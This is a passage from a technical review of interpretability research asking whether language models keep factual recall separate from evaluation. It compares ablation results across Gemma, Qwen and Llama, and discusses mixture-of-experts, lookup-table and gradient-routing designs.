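Here xᵢ are the numbers in the vector x, and g is a scale that the model learns for each of them. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes normalising the input to each attention block and each MLP, and *RATTENTION* (2025), a paper on cheaper attention, attributes the same arrangement to Llama. Gemma models also normalise the output, as *Gemma 2* (2024) explains for the previous generation. For an attention block, the two arrangements are:

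Qwen and Llama: h′ = h + Attn(RMSNorm(h))

Gemma: h′ = h + RMSNorm(Attn(RMSNorm(h)))

The second normalisation makes the heads in a layer depend on one another. Suppose one head writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and g is 1. In Qwen and Llama, the layer adds (3, 4), and removing the second head leaves the first head's 3 unchanged. In Gemma, the layer adds (0.85, 1.13), and removing the second head raises the first head's contribution from 0.85 to 1.41. Ablating one head in a Gemma model therefore also amplifies the others in its layer, which could make two abilities that depend on different heads look entangled.

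This side effect might explain part of the Gemma-3-12B result. Removing three random heads did no harm, but random heads may write smaller vectors, and removing a small vector barely changes the scale. However, a general disturbance from rescaling should also have harmed fact completions and accuracy on StrategyQA and CREAK, and removing the three judging heads hardly affected those. The problem doesn't arise when an experimenter removes a whole MLP, because none of its output remains to be amplified.

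Pretraining data could matter if, as Armstrong and colleagues argue, modules form only where the training text uses different tokens for different abilities. A model family might then separate facts from evaluations better if its training text more often kept them apart. The training target could matter too. Most models learn to predict the next token in the text. Gemma 3 models are trained by distillation, which means they learn to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to a sample of 256 tokens at each position. They therefore learn how plausible various continuations are, which is a little like grading them. It is unknown whether this brings recall and evaluation closer together.

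Post-training could add components for giving verdicts, or teach a model to reach verdicts with the components that already recall facts. Vasava and Jiang's study of the grading model Themis suggests that post-training makes only modest changes, since Themis's routing was already present in the general-purpose model it was built from. Feldhus and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether Gemma-3-12B was entangled before post-training.

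### How the three families were made

The technical reports describe differences on all four counts.

| | Gemma-3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Five local layers per global layer | Global in every layer | Global in every layer |
| Normalisation | Before and after each block | Before each block | Before each block |
| Pretraining data | 12 trillion tokens (12B) or 14 trillion (27B), including images | 18 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic | About 15 trillion tokens |
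| Pretraining target | A teacher model's probabilities | The next token | The next token |
| Post-training | Distillation from a large assistant model, then reinforcement learning | Over a million example answers, then two stages of preference training | Example answers, selection of the best replies, then preference training |

Llama-3.1 has the plainest design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a standard transformer, little changed from Llama 2, and attributes its better performance mainly to data and scale. About half of its pretraining tokens are general knowledge, a quarter are mathematics and reasoning, 17% are code and 8% are multilingual text. Meta reduced the share of over-represented categories such as arts and entertainment.

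The Qwen team went further in shaping its data, using earlier Qwen models to score and filter text and to write new text about mathematics, code and factual subjects. It also cut the share of text from e-commerce, social media and entertainment. People most often give opinions of products and of each other in these kinds of text, so Qwen2.5 may have been trained on relatively little everyday evaluation. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives no comparable breakdown, so the two families can't be compared on this point.

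Qwen2.5's post-training included direct practice in verification, both through fact-checking against structured data such as tables and through 70,000 logic questions, some true-or-false or multiple-choice. Gemma 3's post-training included examples that encourage hedging and refusing, to reduce false statements. Either kind of practice could plausibly change how a model connects facts to verdicts, but the models' reports cover only the effect on benchmark scores.

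Gemma differs from both Qwen and Llama in at least five ways: its local layers, its extra normalisation, its training on images, its distillation during pretraining, and a further normalisation of the query and key vectors inside each head. All five fit the contrast between Gemma and the other two families equally well, and testing the same five models on more tasks would not help to choose among these explanations.

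### Clues from the larger Gemma model

Gemma-3-27B has the same pattern of local and global layers as the 12B model, the same normalisation and nearly the same training recipe, yet removing its Latent Evaluator did not impair verification. The shared features therefore cannot be enough to cause the impairment in the 12B model. They may cause it only in combination with something else, such as the model's smaller size.

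Feldhus and colleagues propose that modularity appears at a different scale in each family, by 7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 but only somewhere between 12 and 27 billion in Gemma-3. That would fit the results, but they tested only two sizes from each of these families and one Llama model. A single unusual training run for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model would produce the same pattern.

Recall, unlike verification, suffered in both Gemma models. On completions such as "The capital of X is", the 12B model lost 13 points more than under the random control, and the 27B model lost 16 points more. Removing only the three heads left recall in the 12B model intact, so the loss came from MLPs. Its presence at both sizes suggests a cause that the two models share, in their design or their training. The verification and recall problems probably have different causes, because they involve different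 components and only the recall problem appears in both models.

### The circuits removed were not the same size

A simpler explanation for much of the contrast is that the researchers ablated widely varying numbers of components across the models. They ablated the components that the Latent Evaluators for grammar, entailment and similarity had in common.

| Model | MLPs removed | Heads removed | Exam accuracy after random removal |
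|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 1 | 20–23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0 | 21–22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4 | 3 | 28–56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 0 | 49–63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 0 | 45–80% |

Qwen2.5-7B lost nine of its 28 MLPs and Llama-3.1-8B lost eight of its 32. Removing that many MLPs at random reduced both models to guessing, which scores 25% on these four-option questions. Removing the Latent Evaluator could hardly lower scores further, so neither model could have failed the exam test. Gemma-3-12B lost only four of its 48 MLPs, so its random control stayed well above chance in one subject, clinical knowledge, where the test could have detected a failure.

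Qwen2.5-7B kept all its accuracy on CREAK without its Latent Evaluator, but fell to chance without random sets of components of the same size. This shows that the Latent Evaluator matters less for checking CREAK's claims than a typical set of that size. But the random sets could include the earliest MLPs, and models often break down without their first layers, whatever the task.

Both larger models could have failed the exam test, but neither did. However, the ablation removed only two or three MLPs and no heads from them, while Gemma-3-12B's problem with exam questions came largely from its heads. Qwen2.5-7B was the only other model with a head in the ablated set, and removing that one head had almost no effect. So the experiment did not test whether three late heads in a Qwen or Llama model would matter as much as they do in Gemma-3-12B.

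The recall test has similar weaknesses. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B got fewer than 12% of completions right after either kind of removal, too few for a useful comparison. Qwen2.5-14B lost 8 points without its Latent Evaluator, not much less than the 11 and 13 points that the two Gemma models lost. It passed because random removal also lowered its score by 8 points on average. That average comes from three random sets with a standard deviation of 17 points, so one set probably caused most of the drop. With more random sets, Qwen2.5-14B might have looked more like Gemma.

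Feldhus and colleagues made one comparison that avoids the problem of guessing. They traced the circuits that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B use to check CREAK claims and measured how much of the Latent Evaluator these circuits contained. Depending on the settings, the share was 71–92% in Gemma and 36–64% in Qwen, compared with about 5% for random sets. Verifying claims therefore seems to overlap more with judging in Gemma. But for StrategyQA the share was high in both models, at 53–94% in Gemma and 76–90% in Qwen. The two models differ, but less sharply than the exam results suggest.

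### Where different families recall facts

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that families organise knowledge differently, although it did not study judgment. The researchers compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 factual sentences for each model that it completed correctly. They focused on the last token of each sentence's subject, where Geva and colleagues had found that early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes.

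The first experiment used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject, restores one attention block or one MLP at a time, and measures that component's effect as the resulting rise in the answer's probability. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had the largest effects, though early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large. In the Qwen models, early attention stood out along with early MLPs.

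The second experiment tested whether the recovered information depended specifically on attention or on the MLPs. In the layers where the effects were most concentrated, the researchers restored the model's state as before but held the output of one or the other at its noisy value.

| Model | Effect lost with attention held | Effect lost with MLPs held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
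| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

This result seems to contradict the first experiment, because the MLPs matter most in every model, including Qwen. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. That is plausible, and the same kind of compensation can hide a component's role in any ablation. Even so, the result makes it hard to claim that Qwen models store their facts in attention instead of MLPs.

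In their third experiment, they blocked either attention or the MLPs by setting their updates to zero at the last token of the subject, in five consecutive layers at a time. They then took the model's 50 highest-scoring tokens and calculated the percentage that matched words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Near-synonyms counted as matches if a separate language model rated their similarity at 0.7 or more, so "fight" would match "combat" (0.71) but "movie" would not match "cinema" (0.68).

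| Models | Where early blocking did the most damage |
|---|---|
| Most GPT models | MLPs |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B | MLPs |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Attention |
| Most Qwen2.5 models | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MLPs |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Attention and MLPs |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Inconsistent |

The score counts words associated with the subject, whether or not they answer the question. It therefore shows which components retrieve these words, but is a less direct measure of whether the model can recall a particular fact. Still, restoration and blocking both indicate that early attention has a larger effect in Qwen models than in most GPT and Llama models.

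The difference between the families remained when Choe and colleagues tested 100 sentences whose subjects were single tokens. They ran this test because early attention might matter only because many names span several tokens, and a model has to combine "Space" and "Needle" before it can recall anything about the building. With single-token subjects, the word after the subject also became more important in all of these models, perhaps because a single token gives the model less room to gather information.

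### Is the site of recall inherited?

The DeepSeek models in the study help separate the effects of early and later training. DeepSeek made them by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its much larger model, R1. In the restoration experiment, they resembled the models they came from, with a clear role for early attention in those based on Qwen but not in the one based on Llama. If later training determined where a model recalls facts, they should have become alike, because they were all trained on R1's text.

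Blocking mostly gave the same result in the distilled models as in their originals, though results were inconsistent for the 7B model and mixed for the 14B one. Where recall happens therefore seems to be inherited mainly from the original model, which makes post-training an unlikely cause of the difference between families. The comparison can't show whether design or pretraining is the cause, because a distilled model inherits both the original's design and what it learned in pretraining.

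Choe and colleagues also looked for a design feature that could explain the pattern. None of those they checked did:

- Models with MLPs 8,192 and 14,336 units wide relied on early MLPs, while models with widths in between, 8,960 and 13,824, relied on early attention.
- The Qwen models with the fewest attention heads (336) and the most (1,920) both relied on attention, while Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024, relied on MLPs.
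- Llama and Qwen models use the same grouped-query attention but recall facts differently.
- Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2's, but its recall resembles GPT-2's.

This rules out any one of these features as the sole explanation, though a combination could still be responsible. The researchers did not check one obvious difference, the constants that Qwen2.5 adds when computing its query, key and value vectors. Llama has no such constants, but GPT-2 has them and still recalls facts mainly through MLPs, so they can't be the whole explanation.

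Llama-3.2-3B is the hardest model to explain by architecture. Its design is much the same as that of the other Llama models, but blocking its early attention did the most damage. Restoration showed no clear role for early attention in this model, so the two methods give conflicting results. Either at least one of the methods is unreliable for some models, or models of one design can differ as much as models from separate families.

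The study included no Gemma models, so it can't explain their losses, but it does show a problem with comparing families. Removing early MLPs will hit the main site of recall in most GPT and Llama models but leave part of it in place in Qwen models. Researchers who apply the same ablation to two families may therefore be causing different damage in each.

### Heads with separate roles

Families also differ in how cleanly their attention heads divide the work within a single task. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where the answer is "True". They sorted heads into three roles by what the heads attend to:

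- Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas that divide the problem into parts.
- Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, gather the information in each part at its last token.
- Fact-retrieval heads, in middle and late layers, look back from the question to the words "True" and "False".

The researchers then mean-ablated the 8, 16, 32 or 64 leading heads in each role and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads with no role. These are the results for two of the roles when the facts came first in the prompt.

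| Model | Intact | 8 transmission heads removed | 8 splitting heads removed | 64 transmission heads removed | 64 splitting heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.6% | 80.4% | 84.6% | 62.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.4% | 45.2% | 47.0% | 41.2% | 41.2% |

In Qwen3-8B, the damage grew steadily with the number of heads removed and depended on their role. Qwen3-14B behaved similarly, and removing random heads from it did no harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy dropped by five points whichever role the researchers removed, and it stayed at exactly 55.2% as they removed more heads, probably because the damaged model gave the same answer to every problem. Mistral-7B collapsed after losing eight heads of either role, but removing random heads also greatly reduced its accuracy, so the collapse is weak evidence about roles.

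This contrast may have little to do with design, because the models also differ in how well they do the task. Across the full set of problems, Qwen3-8B answered 87.0% correctly when the facts came first, compared with 63.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 65.1% for Mistral-7B. Guessing would score about 50%. When a model can barely do a task, an experimenter has little working mechanism to study. Chen and colleagues suggest that models with spare capacity implement the roles more cleanly. The Qwen3 models are also a newer generation than the Qwen2.5 models that Feldhus and colleagues tested.

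In all four models, the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. Llama and Mistral reached the first two stages earlier than Qwen3. Families can therefore share a general procedure but differ in which layers carry it out and how many spare components they have. An ablation at 50% of a network's depth might disrupt a step in one family that another has already finished.

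A model family may be modular for one pair of abilities and entangled for another. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that suppressing the signal behind refusals lowered moral-judgment accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604 in Llama-3.1-8B, but had no more effect than the control in OLMo-3 or Qwen2.5. This counts against sparse attention as a general cause of entanglement, because Llama uses global attention in every layer, while three of every four layers in OLMo-3 use local attention with a window of 4,096 tokens (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

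### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares models that share their training data and recipe but differ in one design feature. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that keeps most of the OLMo-3 7B design but replaces most of its attention layers. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), the replacements are recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. They keep a running summary of the text and don't look back at each earlier token. The two models are nearly matched, but the hybrid has two fewer heads in each layer, followed a slightly different learning rate schedule, and used the data mix from the larger OLMo-3 32B. Its developers also trained models for controlled comparisons of the architecture alone, and those would suit the purpose better.

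Running the same ablations on such a pair would show whether replacing attention layers changes the overlap between knowledge and judgment, but it would not test Gemma's extra normalisation or its local windows. Google has trained some models that could be used to test the windows. To choose Gemma 3's design, its researchers compared models with different ratios of local to global layers, up to seven to one, and found minimal differences in perplexity. These models would still be worth ablating, because two models can predict text equally well and organise their abilities differently. Testing the normalisation would require training two versions of one model, with and without the second rescaling step.

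Researchers could test the effect of post-training by ablating a base model and its assistant version, which share the same design and pretraining. If Gemma-3-12B's base version shows the same losses, post-training didn't cause them. Testing the effect of pretraining data would require training models of the same design on different text.

Each comparison also needs several training runs per design, starting from different random weights. Otherwise a difference between two models could be due to chance in a single run, as the Gemma-3-12B result might be. The ablations should remove the same number of heads and MLPs from every model, and few enough that the random control stays well above chance. The models can be small, since training dozens of large ones would be too expensive, but they have to be good enough at both recall and rating for an ablation to lower their scores measurably.

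## Does building modules into the architecture make separation easier?

Han and colleagues found that groups of neurons with distinct functions can emerge without anyone planning them. Designers can also build a model with separate parts from the start, and some control what each part learns. That control seems to matter more than having separate parts. Parts left free to specialise during training rarely match recognisable abilities. But developers who decide which text can change which weights can later remove much of what a model learned about a subject such as biology, with only a small loss in everything else. These methods have so far isolated subjects and kinds of reasoning. None of the studies of these designs tested whether a model could still grade an answer after losing a module.

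### How a mixture of experts divides the work

In a mixture-of-experts layer, each of the alternative MLPs is an expert, and a router chooses among them for each token. It computes a score for each expert from the token's vector h, keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights:

MoE(h) = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. Command A+, an open model from the company Cohere, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token, plus one that is always on. It therefore uses only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters for each token, so running it takes much less computation than its size suggests.

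Experts need not specialise by topic or ability, because training favours whatever routing improves the prediction of the next token. Developers also usually add a penalty for uneven use, which makes experts less likely to specialise in rare subjects. The router chooses experts separately for each token in every layer. Since 128 experts can form about 1.4 trillion groups of eight, an ability can depend on a combination of experts that changes from token to token.

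According to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near full performance*, experts in standard models tend to respond to shallow patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. In a sentence about Australia's capital, one expert might handle "of" and another the full stop, with none devoted to geography or truth. The article also describes EMO, a model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and UC Berkeley trained to develop modules. EMO performs almost as well with 12.5% of its experts as with all of them.

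### A search for modules in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether Command A+ has groups of experts that serve one language or ability. They pre-registered the test, fixing their hypotheses before running any ablations. First they ran labelled text through the model and recorded which experts the router chose. For each of six kinds of text (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), they selected the 16 experts used most heavily on that text compared with other text.

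They also measured the overlap between the top experts for different kinds of text, as a fraction of all the experts in the two sets.

| Model | Two languages | A language and a task or ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Command A+ | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

If the sets are equal in size, an overlap of 0.40 means that a language and an ability share 57% of their top experts in Command A+, compared with 32% in Qwen3. The models differ in depth and the researchers used different texts for each, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable. Earlier work had already found separate experts for languages and tasks in Qwen3, so this result mainly shows that the method can detect a division when there is one. The researchers did not test the method on a model known to have no modules, which would have shown how often it detects a division that doesn't exist.

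To ablate a group, they set the router's scores for its 16 experts to minus infinity, so the router sent each token to the next-best experts instead. This disrupts the layer less than setting an expert's output to zero, because the layer still combines eight experts, but it also lets the model compensate more easily.

A group counted as a module if removing it raised the loss on its own kind of text by more than the average for about ten random groups of 16 experts plus two standard deviations, and raised the loss on any other kind of text by at most a third as much as on its own. A stricter version required both conditions to hold even at the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals. The results below are in nats and come mostly from text that the researchers had not used to choose the experts.

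| Group removed | Rise on its own text | Random threshold | Largest rise on other text | Basic test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
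| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic group passed both tests. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. The main experiment used Command A+ compressed to 4-bit weights, but the Arabic result was almost identical at full precision (1.81 nats). The table compares languages only with other languages and abilities only with other abilities, so it doesn't show whether removing the Arabic experts also harmed mathematics.

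### Why most of the modules dissolved

Except for general reasoning, the other groups affected their own kind of text more than random groups did. They failed because the damage spread to other kinds of text or because the result depended on how it was measured.

Spanish looked separate on one collection of passages. On Wikipedia articles, removing the Spanish experts also harmed the model's Arabic, and the Spanish group passed the basic test by only 0.002 nats. At full precision, it failed by 0.015 nats. The Spanish and Arabic groups shared only two experts, and Salomone and colleagues did not establish whether those two caused the damage.

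The mathematics group looked separate when the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to correct solutions. When the model had to solve the problems itself, removing the group lowered accuracy by 16 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The samples contained only 25 and 80 questions, so these drops are about four and nine questions.

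The result for code was almost the opposite. Removing the code experts did not change accuracy on 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss by 1.29 nats on the text of programming problems and by 0.62 nats on mathematics problems. The experts clearly help the model predict text about code, but 60 problems are too few to show whether it needs them to write code.

Salomone and colleagues suggest that languages separate more easily than abilities because a language has its own script and vocabulary, while different abilities share computations. Armstrong and colleagues explain the neurons they found in a similar way. Distinctive tokens may help a module form, but they do not guarantee one. Chinese has a distinctive script, yet removing its experts damaged English more than half as much as it damaged Chinese.

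The model also has a lot of redundancy. When the researchers disabled up to 32 of the experts most widely shared between kinds of text, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by only about 11 points in total. An ablation of 16 experts could therefore miss an ability that other parts of the model can also provide.

They did not look for experts that evaluate. Anyone who does will face the same measurement problem, because removing a group of experts could make reviews harder for the model to predict without changing the ratings it gives them. The test would have to measure the model's verdicts directly, in more than one answer format.

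### Experts modelled on brain networks

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) assigned the experts' roles in advance. They started with five ordinary language models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, including its attention heads. They named the copies after four functions of human brain networks: language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router sends each token to one copy in each layer.

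The training had three stages:

- OpenAI's o1 model wrote step-by-step answers to about 3,000 questions, and GPT-4o assigned each sentence to one of the four experts. Each expert learned from the sentences assigned to it.
- The researchers froze the experts and trained only the router on the same answers.
- They then trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples, with the router free to choose.

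The division largely remained after the third stage, even though that stage had far more examples than the first two. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert lowered performance on every benchmark. On MMLU and BigBench-Hard, the model relied mainly on one expert for some groups of questions and on several for others.

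An expert's name can still be misleading. When the researchers compared responses to sentences and to strings of invented words, the language expert had the most selective units in the early layers, but the world expert did in the later layers. Removing the world expert might therefore damage language as well as knowledge.

The specialised models generally matched or outperformed both ordinary versions trained on the same data and versions with four copies of each layer but no assigned roles. The main drawback is that the model has to store all four copies in memory, even though a token uses only one. No one has shown that the method works above 3 billion parameters.

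The researchers tested the ablated models on reasoning and exam knowledge, but not on grading. They also compared the intact models with people on psychological tasks that included risk-taking and awareness of one's own accuracy, which are closer to everyday judgment. Repeating those tasks after removing each expert would be informative.

Adding a fifth expert for judgment would require labels that separate judgment from recall. The current labels apply to whole sentences, so "Canberra is the capital, so the answer is correct" would go to a single expert, even though it contains both a fact and a judgment.

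### A lookup table inside the model

An expert is a general-purpose network that can learn almost anything. A table of stored vectors is more limited, so it is a better candidate for a module that holds knowledge but not judgment. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), most of them at DeepSeek, added such a table, called Engram, to two of the 30 layers in a mixture-of-experts model.

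At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, such as "the Great" and "Alexander the Great". A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning text into a row number, finds a stored vector for each phrase. Different phrases can land on the same row, so Engram uses several hash functions and joins the vectors they retrieve into one vector, e. A gate α then controls how much of it enters the residual stream:

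α = sigmoid( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(W_K e) / √d )

h′ = h + α W_V e

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, W_K and W_V are learned matrices, and d is the length of h. The second equation leaves out a small step that mixes neighbouring positions. When the retrieved vector fits the context poorly, α is close to zero and the table contributes almost nothing.

The researchers compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 selectable experts in each layer. The other had 55 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for a table.

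| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (recall) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| TriviaQA (recall) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% |

The table improved reasoning more than recall. Cheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary model uses its early layers to assemble familiar names and phrases. In an example from earlier research, a model took six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". Engram supplies a vector for such a phrase immediately, leaving more layers for other work. This is supported by the finding that activations at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. The design therefore does not appear to reduce accuracy. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in the computer's ordinary memory slowed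 text generation by at most 2.8%.

They then set the table's output to zero in the trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original level, with TriviaQA the lowest, while scores on reading comprehension stayed at 81–93%. Merullo and colleagues produced the same kind of split between recalled and supplied information by removing low-curvature weights, but theirs was much smaller.

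The percentages exaggerate how well reading survived, because several of the reading tests are multiple-choice, so part of each of those scores comes from guessing. The model also never ran without the table during training, so some of the damage may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar input. The researchers mention this problem and limit their conclusions to facts and reading. They report no random control, such as removing a similar number of parameters from the experts.

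It is also unclear whether the table holds the facts or only helps the model to recognise what a question is about. The gate opens at the end of names such as "the Milky Way", but also of stock phrases such as "By the way". If later layers store the facts, removing the table could still block access to them, much as disabling one neuron impaired recall about Barack Obama in Yona and colleagues' experiment. Removing the table would probably impair verification in either case, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure grading with or without it.

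Other designs, such as *Co-LMLM*, keep the facts outside the network. Cheng and colleagues cite two more, RETRO and PlugLM, which retrieve information from an external store that developers can edit without retraining the model. These stores make it easier to know which facts an experimenter has removed, although the network may still store some facts in its weights.

### Training that decides where knowledge goes

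Developers can also confine a subject to chosen weights by controlling how the model learns. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which determines how that weight changes after each example. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the researchers blocked some of these gradients, so that certain text could change only certain parts of the model. For an activation x, they used

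x′ = m × x + (1 − m) × stop(x)

Here stop(x) has the same value as x but passes no gradient back. The mask m is 1 where the model may learn from the example and 0 where it may not. Because x′ always equals x, the mask affects what the model learns from an example but not the model's output on that example.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that predicting the word "California" could train only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that dimension was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words there. They call this effect absorption. No one can label every relevant sentence in a training set, but absorption can draw some of the unlabelled material into the same place.

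Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a related method to isolate biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

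After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and one that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general performance, the model with the zeroed weights was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model. Its performance on the neighbouring subjects fell between theirs.

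The knowledge was also hard to restore. Further training on biology took 350 steps to bring the model back to normal, compared with 50 for a model treated with a standard unlearning method. However, the approach reduced general performance by about as much as losing 5–6% of the training compute would.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built the division into the architecture as well. Beside each main MLP they placed several small ones, one for each subject they might want to remove:

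output = E_core(h) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h)

Setting mᵢ to 0 switches off the module for subject i. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, but trains the rest of the model only some of the time. For some general text, the researchers switch on a random module, so that the model's general abilities don't depend on which modules are present.

They measured performance by a compute ratio, the share of a standard model's training needed to predict text on a subject as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means the tested model performs as well as the fully trained standard model. In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio averaged 0.95 for topics whose modules stayed on and was 0.94 for general text. For one topic whose module was removed, it was 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never seen stories on that topic. The ratio stays well above zero because general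 knowledge of English is enough to predict most words in any story. Removing a module therefore leaves a model that resembles one never trained on the topic, but it can still write a good deal about it.

The method also worked on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million parameters. It required no extra training compute and increased the active MLP parameters by at most 10%. When half the training data had no labels, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for models trained on filtered data. In tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models showed a wider gap between kept and removed subjects, although the two largest sizes had only one training run each.

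Similar methods can isolate memorised passages instead of subjects. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reserves neurons for text that recurs in the training data and activates the same ones each time a given passage appears. When half of the repetitions activated the wrong neurons, the method isolated memorised text less well.

Shilov et al. and Roland et al. measured only how well their models predicted text, not how well the models evaluated answers. Text prediction may not show what a model can do with its knowledge. A model without its virology module would probably be worse at marking virology answers, but neither group measured how much worse.

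Judgment would be harder to isolate in this way than virology. Only a small share of text is about viruses, while evaluation occurs in reviews, arguments, fiction and everyday conversation. The main network would learn to evaluate from all the unlabelled text, and absorption would have to move most of that learning into the module. Researchers could instead route only the tokens that express verdicts, such as "Yes" or a rating, but that might isolate what Feldhus and colleagues call Task Formatters and leave the evaluation in the main network.

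### Could a judge work without its store of facts?

Suppose a developer managed to put all of a model's facts in a removable store and all of its judgment elsewhere. Without the store, the model should still be able to rate grammar or the tone of a review, because the prompt contains nearly everything it needs. But it could not reliably check the claim that Canberra is Australia's capital, even if the parts that compare claims with facts were undamaged.

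A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Assume that a model gives the right verdict whenever it can recall the relevant fact, and otherwise guesses between true and false. If it can recall a share k of the facts, its accuracy on a balanced set of claims is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

Engram's 27-billion-parameter model recalls 50.7% of the answers on TriviaQA with its table, so it would judge about 75% of such claims correctly. If it keeps 29% of that score without the table, it would recall about 15% of the answers and judge about 57% of the claims correctly. The drop might be smaller, because Elhelo and colleagues found signs that a model needs less knowledge to recognise an answer than to produce one.

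When it lacked the facts, the model could keep giving ratings instead of refusing to answer. It could base them on features such as length, which already influence automatic judges in Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments. Its verdicts would then look like those of a model that had lost its judgment. Researchers could distinguish lost knowledge from lost judgment by supplying the correct answer with some of the questions.

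| Damage | Completing a fact | Grading without the correct answer | Grading with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts removed, judging intact | Fails | Near chance | Accurate |
| Judging removed, facts intact | Accurate | Near chance | Near chance |

Engram's reading comprehension results make the first row plausible, since the model without its table could still use much of the information in a prompt. Comparing an answer with a reference is similar to reading comprehension, but not the same.

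An editable store would allow a more precise test. A researcher could replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" in the entry for Australia's capital and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If the model then marked "Canberra" wrong and "Sydney" right, but graded everything else as before, it would be getting its facts from the store and using other parts to compare answers against them. If it still marked "Canberra" right, it must be getting the fact from somewhere else, such as its weights.
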